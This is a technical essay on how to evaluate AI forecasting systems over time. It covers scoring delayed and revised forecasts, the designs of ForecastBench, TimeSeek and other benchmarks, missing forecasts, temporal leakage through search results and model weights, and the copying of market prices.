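Choe and Ramdas applied their main method to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The bookmakers' Brier score was better than FiveThirtyEight's by between 0.0006 and 0.0027, and it took roughly 10,000 games, about four seasons, to establish that the bookmakers were ahead. Choe and Ramdas stress that this result describes only past performance, and that predicting future performance from it requires further assumptions. This limit matters for AI systems whose developers keep changing them.

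### Many forecasts waiting for one outcome

The basic method does not fit a forecast path because it assumes that each forecaster makes one forecast per event and that the outcome is known before the next round. If a forecaster makes 100 daily forecasts of one event, none can be scored until the event settles, and then all 100 can be scored at once.

A grader can treat each question as one round and use the difference between two systems' time-averaged scores as the round's result. This works if each question opens after the previous one settles. If questions overlap, the method compares the scores the systems could expect given everything known when the previous question settled. By then the next question may be nearly decided, so the comparison of early forecasts on that question partly relies on hindsight.

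Choe and Ramdas have a solution for a fixed delay, such as a daily forecast of rain three days ahead. They split the forecasts into three streams, the first with those made on days 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second with those from days 2, 5, 8, and the third with those from days 3, 6, 9. Within each stream, each forecast's outcome is known before the next forecast is made. A separate sceptic bets on each stream, and the grader averages the sceptics' money.

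The average needs a correction, because outcomes in one stream can give information about how the open bets in another will end. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) describes a rule that averages the highest amount each sceptic has reached and multiplies the threshold by e × ln(h), where h is the number of streams. For daily forecasts made a week ahead (h = 7), the threshold rises from $20 to about $106.

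Splitting the data into separate streams requires even more outcomes. If a sceptic starts with $1 and gains 1% per outcome, a single stream reaches $20 after about 300 outcomes. With seven streams, each needs about 470 outcomes to reach $106, or about 3,300 in total.

Choe and Ramdas's *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) offers an alternative (a filtration is a record of what was known at each moment). Its method reduces each sceptic's highest amount before averaging, using the same formula however long the delay. This makes the average valid whenever the grader stops. With a standard version of the formula, a peak of $1,000 counts as about $21.

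The evidence can weaken quickly as the delay grows. When Choe and Ramdas compared two ways of correcting rain forecasts for Brussels, the sceptics' average was over $100 for one-day forecasts, $1.66 for two-day forecasts and $0.12 for three-day forecasts. The drop may be partly because the better method had a smaller real advantage at longer lead times. In 2023 they called finding a tight confidence sequence for delayed forecasts an open problem.

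Repeated forecasts give more evidence when a new outcome arrives every day. But 100 forecasts of one election, made at 100 different lead times, are all scored against the same outcome.

### Missing forecasts

Systems crash, join late or skip questions, so their averages cover different cases. In this example, System D is worse than System C on both kinds of question but has the better average.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average Brier score |
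|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 50 answered, score 0.05 | 50 answered, score 0.25 | 0.150 |
| System D | 50 answered, score 0.06 | 10 answered, score 0.27 | 0.095 |

The usual remedy is common-case scoring, which hurricane forecasters call a homogeneous comparison. On the 60 questions that both systems answered, C scores 0.083 and D scores 0.095. For revised forecasts, the cases must match by day as well as by question. System A from the first section averaged 0.432 over 100 days, but it would have averaged 0.121 if it had started on day 61. System B averaged 0.21 over those last 40 days, so a common-case comparison would then put A ahead and leave out the 60 days on which B was better.

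Choe and Ramdas show that a comparison on selected rounds is valid if the selection uses only information available before each outcome. A grader can therefore compare two systems on the days when both issued a forecast, but can't drop days after seeing the results. The conclusion applies only to the selected days. If a system answers only when it has unusually good information, scoring only the shared days will make it look better than it would if it answered every question.

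Common-case scoring also wastes data when there are many systems. If 20 systems each answer a random 80% of 1,000 questions, all 20 will have answered only about 12 of them. Comparing systems two at a time keeps more data, but each pair is then scored on a different set of questions, so C can beat D, D can beat E and E can beat C.

Statistical adjustment uses all the data. The grader fits a model of the form

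Score = system's effect + difficulty of that question on that day + random error

and ranks the systems by their effects. The benchmark ForecastBench ranks models with an adjustment of this kind. The model can link systems that never answered the same question. If D's error is 0.02 lower than C's on the questions they share, and E's is 0.01 lower than D's on another set, the model estimates that E's error is 0.03 lower than C's.

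That estimate is wrong if a question's difficulty depends on the system answering it. E may have beaten D on economics but be bad at the sports questions that C answered. The adjustment also fails if a system skips the questions on which it would have done unusually badly for their difficulty, because the adjustment is based on its usual skill. And if the grader estimates one difficulty per question instead of one per day, a system that joins late still benefits from the easier final days.

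A grader can instead fill each gap with a default forecast announced in advance. A default of 50% penalises missing forecasts on most questions, while a default equal to the human crowd's forecast lets a weak system improve its score by not forecasting.

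## What AI forecasting benchmarks do about time

Most benchmarks for language-model forecasters ask each question once. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* poses every question as of one past date, and the Metaculus bot tournaments take one forecast within 90 minutes. A few newer benchmarks take forecasts at several lead times, and fewer still let a system revise its earlier forecast.

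### ForecastBench: eight horizons from one issue time

ForecastBench (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Every two weeks the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, releases a new set of questions, and teams have 24 hours to submit forecasts. Each set now has 500 questions of two kinds.

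Software generates 250 dataset questions from data series, such as whether expected inflation will be higher on a given date than it is today. A system gives eight probabilities for each question, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and one, three, five and ten years ahead. The other 250 are market questions, taken from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. A system gives one probability for each of these, for the final answer, whenever it comes.

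The eight probabilities for a dataset question have one issue time and eight valid times, like a single noon forecast from the National Hurricane Center. They aren't a forecast path, which would need successive forecasts for the same date. ForecastBench doesn't collect those because a submission is final.

Under this design, a new system is also scored only on short lead times at first. The institute's preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions, lists a system about ten days after its first submission, when only its seven-day forecasts can be scored. The main leaderboard waits 50 days, by which time the 30-day forecasts can be scored too. The superforecasters answered in July 2024, so their scores now include forecasts up to a year ahead. A system that is excellent a week ahead but poor a year ahead could therefore rank beside them for months before its long-range forecasts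 lowered its score.

### Scoring an open question against the crowd

Market questions can stay open for years. Karger and colleagues therefore give each open question a provisional score, the squared distance between the system's forecast and the platform's crowd forecast from the previous day. If a system forecasts 70% and the crowd forecast is 40%, the provisional score is 0.3² = 0.09. Once the question settles, the score against the outcome replaces the provisional one. They argue that the provisional score is a good estimate because crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as settlement approaches.

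While a question is open, this rule rewards predicting the crowd's forecast. If f is the system's forecast and C is the crowd's forecast on the day of scoring, the expected value of (f − C)² is lowest when f equals the value the system expects C to have. Suppose the crowd's forecast is 40% and a system has good evidence for 70%. If the system expects the crowd to move halfway to 70% by the scoring day, its best report is 55%. If it expects the crowd not to move, its best report is 40%. Reporting 70% gives the best expected score once the question resolves, but a worse one until then.

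The provisional scores are also too low, which makes forecasters look better than they are. If the crowd's probability c is right, the expected final score of a forecast f is (f − c)² + c(1 − c), and the provisional score leaves out the second term. A system that copies a crowd forecast of 40% gets a provisional score of 0, but its expected final score is 0.24. Adding c(1 − c) would put open and settled questions on the same scale, much as Raghu and colleagues do for tasks cut off before the end.

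A leaderboard that ignores open questions rewards forecasters for exaggerating the chance of yes, because it counts questions that resolve yes early before it counts those that resolve no. The rule removes this incentive by scoring open questions against the crowd's forecasts, provided the crowd is right on average.

The current leaderboard no longer seems to have that protection. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post that recomputes the benchmark's results, reproduces the superforecasters' published market score using only the 57 of their 90 questions that had settled by August 2026. If open questions no longer count, the incentive to exaggerate has returned.

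### How the ranking adjusts for difficulty

AI systems and superforecasters have answered different questions, so their raw averages aren't comparable. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, explains how the institute adjusts for question difficulty. For dataset questions, the institute fits the kind of model described in the previous section. For market questions on the main leaderboard, it measures a question's difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due.

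A forecaster's adjusted market score is therefore its Brier score minus the market's, and a negative number means it beat the market. On their settled questions the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. The institute then adds the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.0769 in August 2026, to get 0.0596. Finally it converts the result to a scale that Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call the Brier Index:

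Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On the index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one that always says 50% scores 50. The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.0596 converts to 75.6. On a single question, the index is 100 minus the absolute error in percentage points, which isn't a proper score. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged this after a reader pointed it out, and explained that the ranking isn't affected.

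An index that depends on the average difficulty of its question pool changes when the pool changes. Dominus found that the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The market questions had become harder, so the same advantage over the market produced a lower index.

With the adjustment, one can also calculate what a system would score by copying the market. ForecastBench shows participants on the main leaderboard the market price from the day it drew up the questions, ten days before forecasts are due. Some models have repeated that price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

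| Market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Copying the ten-day-old price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| The institute's own test models, shown the old price | 68.1 |
| The same models without a price | 51.5 |

The gap between the two copying strategies roughly measures how much revision improves forecasts. Over 3,175 settled questions, the ten-day-old price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the price on the due date had 0.0767, so ten days of trading lowered the market's score by about 9%. ForecastBench can't show whether an AI system would have improved as much with ten more days of news.

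Dominus also tested 527 entries against the due-date price. Of these, 442 were significantly worse, and none was significantly better after a correction for multiple testing. The due-date price is a hard standard because it was ten days newer than the price in the prompt, so a few of the 442 may still have beaten the price they were shown.

### Who leads ForecastBench

In 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, trailed the superforecasters, scoring 0.101 to their 0.081 (lower is better). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters on the main leaderboard. Cassi's system was the best of the three, and the first from a named developer to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.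 On the preliminary leaderboard, seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters.

The superforecasters still had the best overall score at the start of that month. Lightning Rod, which had its own entry, reports in its post *AI reaches human superforecaster range* that they scored 69.3 and its model came fourth with 67.7. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on this kind of question.

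Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the copying problem remains unexamined. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, it also objects that the comparison relies on forecasts people made once, in mid-2024. The institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. I think the age of the human forecasts matters less for a claim of rough parity than for a ranking, because one point on the index is well within the error bars. The larger gap for scoring forecasters that revise is that neither the humans nor the AI models in the comparison revised their forecasts.

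### TimeSeek: five moments in the life of a market

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) measures how forecasting accuracy changes as a question ages. It uses 150 yes-no markets from the US exchange Kalshi that were open for 2 to 337 days. Ten models forecast each market after 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% of its life, once with web search and once without, for a total of 15,000 forecasts. The models couldn't see the market price, and the search tool returned only pages from before the forecast date.

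Lee and colleagues describe the first and last checkpoints as one day after opening and one day before closing. That is about right for the median market, which lasted 89 days, but in a two-day market the first checkpoint came half an hour after opening.

Skill was measured against the market price at the same moment, so a positive score means the model beat the market. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 scored +0.167 at the first checkpoint, and three other models also beat the market. At the last checkpoint, every model scored below −0.7.

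A skill ratio can fall steeply late in a question's life without the forecasts getting worse. Suppose a model's probability is nine percentage points away from a market price that is exactly right. The error adds 0.09² = 0.0081 to the model's expected Brier score. At a market price of 50%, the market's expected score is 0.25 and the model's skill is −0.03. If the price later reaches 99% and the model is still nine points away, the market's expected score is 0.0099 and the model's skill is −0.82.

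The published skill figures are enough to estimate the raw differences. Each model's pooled skill is an average of its skill at the five checkpoints, weighted by the market's Brier score at each one. Ten models give ten equations for those weights, and one set of weights fits all ten to within 0.001. The absolute level of the market's Brier scores follows from the 129 cases where the price was between 40% and 60%, because its score on those must be close to 0.25.

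| Share of market's life | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market's Brier score (estimate) | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Claude's skill | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| Claude's Brier score minus the market's | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| Average skill of the ten models | −0.01 | −0.20 | −0.49 | −0.67 | −1.11 |
| Average Brier score minus the market's | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.08 | +0.08 |

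From the halfway point to the last checkpoint, average skill fell from −0.49 to −1.11, but the average gap in Brier score hardly changed. Most of that drop in skill comes from dividing the gap by a smaller number. In the first half of the market's life, the models did lose ground to it, and Claude lost more at the very end.

### Why the models fell behind

Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices reflect few trades, so a model may find public information the price has missed, while late prices have absorbed much more information. They call this one plausible interpretation, but the conference abstract for *TimeSeek*, by Shastri, Mostafa and Lee, presents it as the explanation.

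The estimated scores support the first half of the idea. Early prices were poor, with a Brier score of about 0.23. Only 27% of the markets ended in yes, so forecasting 27% for each would have scored 0.20. That would have required knowing the overall rate in advance, but a well-informed market should still have scored close to 0.20.

Two features of the test could produce the same pattern. Lee and colleagues kept only markets that settled after October 2025, the latest reported end date for any of the models' training data. But the longest markets had opened early in 2025. A model forecasting as of spring 2025 may have learned about that summer in training, while the traders who set the price did not yet know what would happen. This would help the models most at the first checkpoint, where GPT-5.2 did better without search (+0.125) than with it (+0.085).

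On the last day, traders could see that day's news, while the search tool excluded it. The models clearly depended on recent news by then, because search raised every model's skill by between 0.73 and 1.71 at the last checkpoint, or roughly 0.05 to 0.12 in Brier score. At the first checkpoint, it changed skill by between −0.08 and +0.21. The late gap between the models and traders may therefore be partly due to the missing day of news, which a forecaster running live could see.

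The effect of time is also hard to separate from the effect of certainty, because prices usually become more extreme as a market nears its end. Seven of the ten models beat the market when its price was within ten points of 50%, but all ten did worse than the market when the price was below 10% or above 90%. Lee and colleagues give no error bars, and every checkpoint uses the same 150 outcomes, only about 40 of which were yes.

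A newer test, *ForecastGym* (2026), shows a similar late gap. It scores each question at several points in time, called states, and avoids the problem of ratios by reporting Brier scores directly. At the last state, the market's Brier score was 0.176.

| Model | Brier score at last state | Gap to market at last state | Average gap over all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 | 0.032 | 0.018 |
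| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 | 0.042 | 0.028 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 | 0.068 | 0.046 |

Every model's gap at the last state was 1.5 to 2 times its average gap. This pattern doesn't depend on GPT-6.1 Sol, whose lead over the others deserves less trust because the model came out after the questions had settled.

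### Other live benchmarks

FutureX releases new questions every week and takes answers on Wednesdays. Chai and colleagues entered three rounds in September 2026 and received their results about two weeks after each one. The questions have four levels of difficulty, from multiple choice to open-ended questions about volatile quantities. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* gives their weights as 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, so most of the score comes from the open-ended questions.

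Each week's questions differ in difficulty, so scores from different weeks aren't comparable. According to *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), FutureX also ranks systems over a sliding eight-week window using a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each system's strength from which systems outscore which, much as chess ratings do. This ranking favors systems that are consistently ahead in fresh, short-range forecasts. A system that notices a mistake later in the week can't correct it.

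Prophet Arena was one of the first live benchmarks to allow revision. It takes events from prediction markets and schedules several prediction times for each one before it settles (*LLM-as-a-Prophet*, 2025). Every model receives the same information at each time, which separates a model's judgement from its skill at searching but doesn't test whether a system would have noticed the news by itself. By late 2025 the benchmark had collected 1,367 settled events.

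*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replays past events and collects forecasts on several dates. It runs each model four times per date on 230 events, and the spread among those runs shows how much of a change from one date to the next is noise. One of its experiments gives the model no memory of earlier dates. Running the same events with and without memory would show whether a model forecasts better when it can see its earlier forecasts. FutureSim, which lets agents change their answers every simulated day, comes closest to how a constantly updating forecaster works.

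*Prediction Arena* (2026) has models trade on live markets with real money and choose when to buy and sell. A model that revises its forecast can trade on the change at once, and it gains or loses money by doing so. Profit is only a rough measure of forecasting, though. An agent that buys at 40 cents and sells at 55 earns 15 cents whatever the outcome, so it can do well by predicting the crowd, as a model can under ForecastBench's provisional scores. It also leaves no forecast to score on days when it doesn't trade.

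*FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on live questions and rewards them according to how the questions resolve. A reward given only at settlement doesn't show which of the agent's earlier steps was wrong.

| Benchmark | When it takes forecasts | Can a system revise? | Questions not yet settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Every two weeks, on new sets | No | First scored against the crowd, now apparently left out |
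| FutureX | Weekly | No | Scored later |
| *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Prophet Arena) | At scheduled times before settlement | Yes | Scored later |
| Lee and colleagues (TimeSeek) | At five points in a market's life | New forecast each time | None, all had settled |
| *ForecastGym* | At several states | New forecast each time | Scored later |
| *Forecast-Dojo* | On several past dates | Yes | None, all had settled |
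| *Prediction Arena* | Whenever the agent trades | Yes | Agent can sell at the market price |

All of these benchmarks have only one outcome per event. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) avoids this by asking about simulated worlds, including games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same point and count how often an event happens, which gives them the true probability q. They can then score a forecast f by (f − q)², which doesn't depend on the luck of a single outcome. On 750 questions with middling probabilities, 24 models had an average error of 0.141 by this measure, while always saying 50% would have scored 0.075.

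But choosing questions by their true probability can make sensible forecasters look bad. Suppose events in the game happen 20% of the time on average, but the researchers select questions with q spread evenly from 0 to 1. Someone with no other information would reasonably say 20% and score 0.173, which is worse than the 0.083 they would get by always saying 50%. Reweighting the questions to undo the selection raised the constant forecast's error from 0.075 to 0.096, but the models' average stayed at about 0.14, so selection doesn't explain their poor scores. If researchers replayed games from several successive points, they could also check each revision against the correct new probability, which is impossible for an election.

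### What one snapshot can't tell

Collecting one forecast per question is an efficient way to compare accuracy on a fixed budget, because new questions add far more evidence than repeated forecasts of old ones.

The ranking of models can depend on the checkpoint chosen. In *TimeSeek*, Gemini 3 Pro ranked eighth of ten models at the first checkpoint and first at the last. All the models faced the same markets at each checkpoint, so the shrinking market score can't have caused the change in order.

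A snapshot also can't distinguish systems that revise differently. Suppose two systems both forecast 60% on the day of the test, so their snapshot scores are identical. One takes two weeks to react to news, while the other reacts the same day but also shifts by five points at random every hour. Detecting the delay or the noise requires at least two forecasts of the same event and a record of the news between them.

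*TimeSeek* collects fresh forecasts on the same question at several points in time, which shows how accuracy changes with lead time. Such forecasts don't show how a system revises if it starts each time without its earlier forecasts and notes. For example, a system can't stick too closely to its first forecast if it never sees that forecast again. A developer who plans to run a forecaster with memory would have to test it with that memory, over the same span of weeks or months and on the same update schedule that its users will get.

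## Leakage of later information into tests of AI forecasters

A live test of a forecaster that revises its predictions lasts until its questions resolve, and by the time a six-month question resolves, the developer may have replaced the model. Developers therefore rely on backtests, in which a system forecasts past events and should have access only to information that was public on a chosen date. A backtest can replay six months of revisions in an afternoon, and the developer can repeat it after every change to the system.

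Temporal leakage happens when information from after the forecast date reaches the system. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leakage through the material a system reads from leakage through the model's weights, which may contain the outcome if it appeared in the training data. A question can also reveal its own answer. Copying human forecasts adds no later information, but it still makes a system look better at forecasting than it is.

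### Questions that give away their answer

A backtest can reveal the answer to a question by including it before its deadline has passed. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" could only have resolved as yes by January 2024, so a system that knows the grader already has the answer can infer it without knowing anything about Sudan. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a visitor from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040.

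Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* had settled early in this way. In PROPHET, a dataset of questions settled by August 2024, at least 10% were trivial for the same reason. Suppose a system's average Brier score is 0.20 without exploiting this pattern. If it uses the pattern to answer 10% of its questions perfectly, its average falls to 0.18. That improvement of 0.02 is larger than the 0.012 that separated the best four models at the last state of *ForecastGym*. Nobody has shown that models exploit the pattern this fully, and Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that such flaws inflated published results.

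The remedy is to use only questions for which the grader could have confirmed any possible answer by now. For a question with a deadline, this usually means waiting until the deadline, even if the answer becomes yes earlier. This rule excludes many long-range questions, which are already scarce.

Writing questions from old news articles creates a related problem, because news mostly reports things that happened. One benchmark built this way asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of this benchmark's yes-no questions correctly by using such clues. This method also misses questions that a forecaster could reasonably have faced. If a company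 closes in the first quarter, few articles mention it afterwards, so hardly anyone will write a question about its third-quarter revenue.

### Search results from the future

Most AI forecasters search the web, and the usual way to backtest them is to tell the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 393 settled Metaculus questions. They had a language model write 10 to 20 searches for each question and collected about 100 pages per question from Google, using the question's opening date as the limit. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions.

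A language model then read each page alongside the correct answer and rated the leak from 0 (nothing relevant from after the limit) to 4 (the page reveals the answer). Two people also rated 134 of the pages. The model's ratings matched theirs 76% of the time, and most of the rest differed by one point.

About a third of the pages from each search engine contained information from after the date limit. At least one page gave strong evidence about the outcome or revealed it for 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, and at least one revealed it outright for 41% and 55%.

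El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leakage on accuracy using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 93 yes-no questions that opened in 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff.

| Pages given to the model | Average pages per question | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Leak-free pages only | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Pages with strong evidence or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
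| Pages with the answer only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

With leak-free pages, the model did no better than without search, and barely better than always predicting 50%. A handful of leaking pages made it look like an excellent forecaster. The researchers chose these 93 questions because each had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the drop to 0.108 measures the effect where a leak exists, not the average effect on a backtest. The result for leak-free pages may also be specific to these questions and this model, because search recorded live improved the score of every model in *ForecastGym*.

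Later information leaked in several ways. Google returned a database of missile launches that was first published in 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches until 2023. The page of a 2016 article listed related stories that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. The subtlest leak was a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and included no war, so a forecaster asked whether there would be a war by 2024 could infer that there would not.

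Older forecast dates leaked more. About 46% of the pages Google returned contained later information when the date limit was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% when it was in 2025, probably because pages had had less time to change. Recent questions can leak too. *ForecastGym* repeated its searches for 60 questions soon after they settled in the autumn of 2026, using each search service's date filter, and compared the results with those it had recorded while the questions were open.

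| Search results | Questions whose results all but gave away the answer | Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded live | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, searched afterwards with filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Serper, searched afterwards with filter | 43% | 0.194 |
| Exa, searched afterwards with filter | 92% | 0.080 |

Exa removed every page it dated after the limit, but 61% of its results had no date and passed through the filter. The pages that leaked later information mostly contained final scores, company earnings and lists of software changes. Sports pages are especially hard to filter by date because a site may publish a preview of a game and later replace it with the result while keeping the original date.

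Even with a perfect date filter, later information would still leak, because the search engine ranks old pages using current information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster tested on a 2018 question about health risks in China would get a hint from the order of the results, even if every page was old.

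Later information can leak into a test even when the forecaster does no searching. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examines forecasts of whether cancer trials will be completed, and warns that a field in a trial's record that looks like part of the original design may have been filled in after the outcome. Unlike most sources of evidence, the US trial registry keeps every posted version of each record, so researchers can check what a record contained at the start.

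### What the model already knows

Backtesters often treat any event after a model's published knowledge cutoff as unknown to the model, but its training data may include later information. The cutoff is meant to tell users when the model's answers become unreliable, not to mark the end of all data collection. For example, a developer may collect people's ratings of the model's answers for training months after gathering the main training text.

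Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked it for the date of Joe Biden's 2023 meeting with Xi Jinping, and it answered that it knew of no such meeting. When they added an instruction that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, which officials didn't announce until 8 November. They don't treat this as proof that the model had later information, because newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October and the model could have guessed the day. But the example shows that a model's denial of knowledge is poor evidence that it lacks the information.

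A model's release date is a safer cutoff for test questions, since nobody can train on events that haven't happened. *ForecastGym* ranks a model only on questions that opened after its release. This guards only against leakage through the weights, because a developer can later add recent facts to the instructions that accompany every conversation.

### Copying the crowd

Many test questions come from prediction markets, so a system may find the market's price while searching. Using the price from the forecast date is legitimate because it was already public, and anyone who only wants the best available forecast should want the system to use it. Using it is a problem when the developer claims that the system matches human forecasters, because the system may have copied their forecast.

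Seeing the market price improves AI forecasters' scores substantially. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that agents with access to market prices all moved towards the crowd's accuracy, and none reliably beat it. Withholding the price worsened the Brier scores of leading models by 0.055 to 0.075, several times more than any improvement from training in the study. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), giving a model the market price but no search closed about 42% of the gap between a model without search and an agent that searches repeatedly. If only one of two systems finds the price, that can therefore reverse which one scores better.

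A forecaster that constantly updates by copying market prices would look especially good. Its forecasts would improve as the event approached, respond to news as fast as the market did, and pass the tests for predictable revisions about as well as the market's prices. These results would not show that the system could understand news by itself.

One response is to hide the market price. *ForecastGym* removes search results that show the question's own price, which made up 6.5% of all results, but an ordinary news article may still quote the odds. Paleka and colleagues instead propose letting every system see the price and scoring only its improvement on it. *Foresight Arena* (2026) measures agents against the market price at the deadline for submitting forecasts, so a forecaster that copies the price gains nothing. The market price is hard to beat. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could see the price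 in a simulated trading test, its Brier score improved by 0.018 but remained 0.010 worse than the market's.

### How leaks distort a forecast path

A developer who backtests revisions must reconstruct what was known at every checkpoint. Suppose the system forecasts a question on five dates. Using pages saved on the last date would leak later information into the first four forecasts, while using only pages saved on the first date would give the system nothing new to react to. *ForecastGym* saved new search results every two days, and 71% of the web addresses were new at a question's second checkpoint, with more than 40% new at later ones. The developer must also run the checkpoints in order, or the system's notes could carry later news into an earlier forecast.

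Leaks also do different amounts of damage at different lead times, and a formula in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows why. Suppose leaked information pulls a forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the outcome. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error, so the Brier score is (1 − w)² times the honest score. For example, if the honest forecast is 40% and the event happens, the score is 0.36. A leak that pulls the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0.

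The gain from a leak is proportional to the honest score, so it is largest when the forecaster would otherwise have been most uncertain. The next table uses assumed but plausible honest scores and the same leak, w = 0.4, at every checkpoint.

| Days before the event | Honest Brier score | Measured score with the leak | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.24 | 0.086 | 0.154 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.065 | 0.115 |
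| 7 | 0.10 | 0.036 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

The developer would conclude that the system forecasts better three months ahead than it really does one week ahead. Revision would seem to matter less than it does, because the score would improve by only 0.08 over the three months instead of 0.22. In Zhang and Stadie's experiments, the pull was weaker on the hardest questions, so the real distortion at 90 days would probably be somewhat smaller.

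If leaks affect only some checkpoints, accuracy can even appear to fall as the event approaches. Suppose a model's training data runs to June, and a backtest has it forecast a September event as of April, July and August. The model may have learned the news from May and June in training, which would leak later information only into the April forecast. For a forecaster that revises, every checkpoint has to fall after the training cutoff, not only the date the question settles.

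In *TimeSeek*, Lee and colleagues tested ten models at five points in a market's life, relying on date-filtered search. If the outcomes had leaked widely, search should have helped a great deal at the first checkpoint, where uncertainty was highest. It raised the models' skill there by only about 0.06 on average, or roughly 0.014 in Brier score, so large early leaks are unlikely. The much bigger gain at the last checkpoint may reflect fresh news, but it may also reflect leakage, because editors are most likely to add the result to articles written in an event's final days.

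### When the last forecasts only read the news

The outcome of a question is often public before the platform settles it. If a minister resigns on a Monday morning and the platform settles the question on Wednesday, a system that forecasts hourly can read the headlines and make about 48 forecasts of 99%. These forecasts don't involve leakage, because the news was public when the system made them, but they aren't predictions. A score based only on the forecast made one day before settlement would use one of these.

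Later information can also leak into tests of prediction markets. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) mainly uses prices from seven days before a market ends, because last-day prices may reflect traders closing their positions on a known result. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) dates 208 geopolitical events by the first report on the web instead of by the market's settlement. One day before the first report, Polymarket prices correctly predicted only 56% of these events, compared with all 51 central-bank decisions in the study. A study that counted back from settlement could have missed that geopolitical events often come as a surprise.

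*ForecastGym* stops collecting evidence at the deadline, the start of the event or the settlement, whichever comes first. This helps with a football match but less with an outcome that develops gradually. When live results appeared to reveal the answer, it was usually because the answer was already public. For example, a film's review score had already passed the threshold in the question.

A grader can deal with this by treating the first reliable report as the moment of settlement and counting zeros from then until the scheduled close. This stays fair because the grader excludes a forecast based only on information that was public when the system made it. However, someone has to find that first report, and when a rumour slowly becomes a fact, choosing the moment takes judgement.

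### Live questions and saved evidence

Testing a forecaster on live questions rules out leakage of the outcome through search or the model's weights, because the outcome doesn't exist yet. The forecaster can still copy other forecasts, and a developer who later improves the system can't repeat the test under the same conditions.

Saving the evidence while questions are open makes the test repeatable. *ForecastGym* sent the same initial searches to four search services, stored the results and later replayed them to the models in order. The 14,377 searches cost only about $130. Models in the replay can't search for anything else, so the method assumes that the recorded searches are the ones a good forecaster would have made. Where models trailed the market badly, the most common cause was a public fact missing from the recorded evidence, so they would probably do better with free access to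 the web. The choice of search service alone changed Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043.

A saved collection of documents also goes out of date, because models trained after the questions have settled may have the outcomes in their training data. Screening the documents more carefully can't prevent this.

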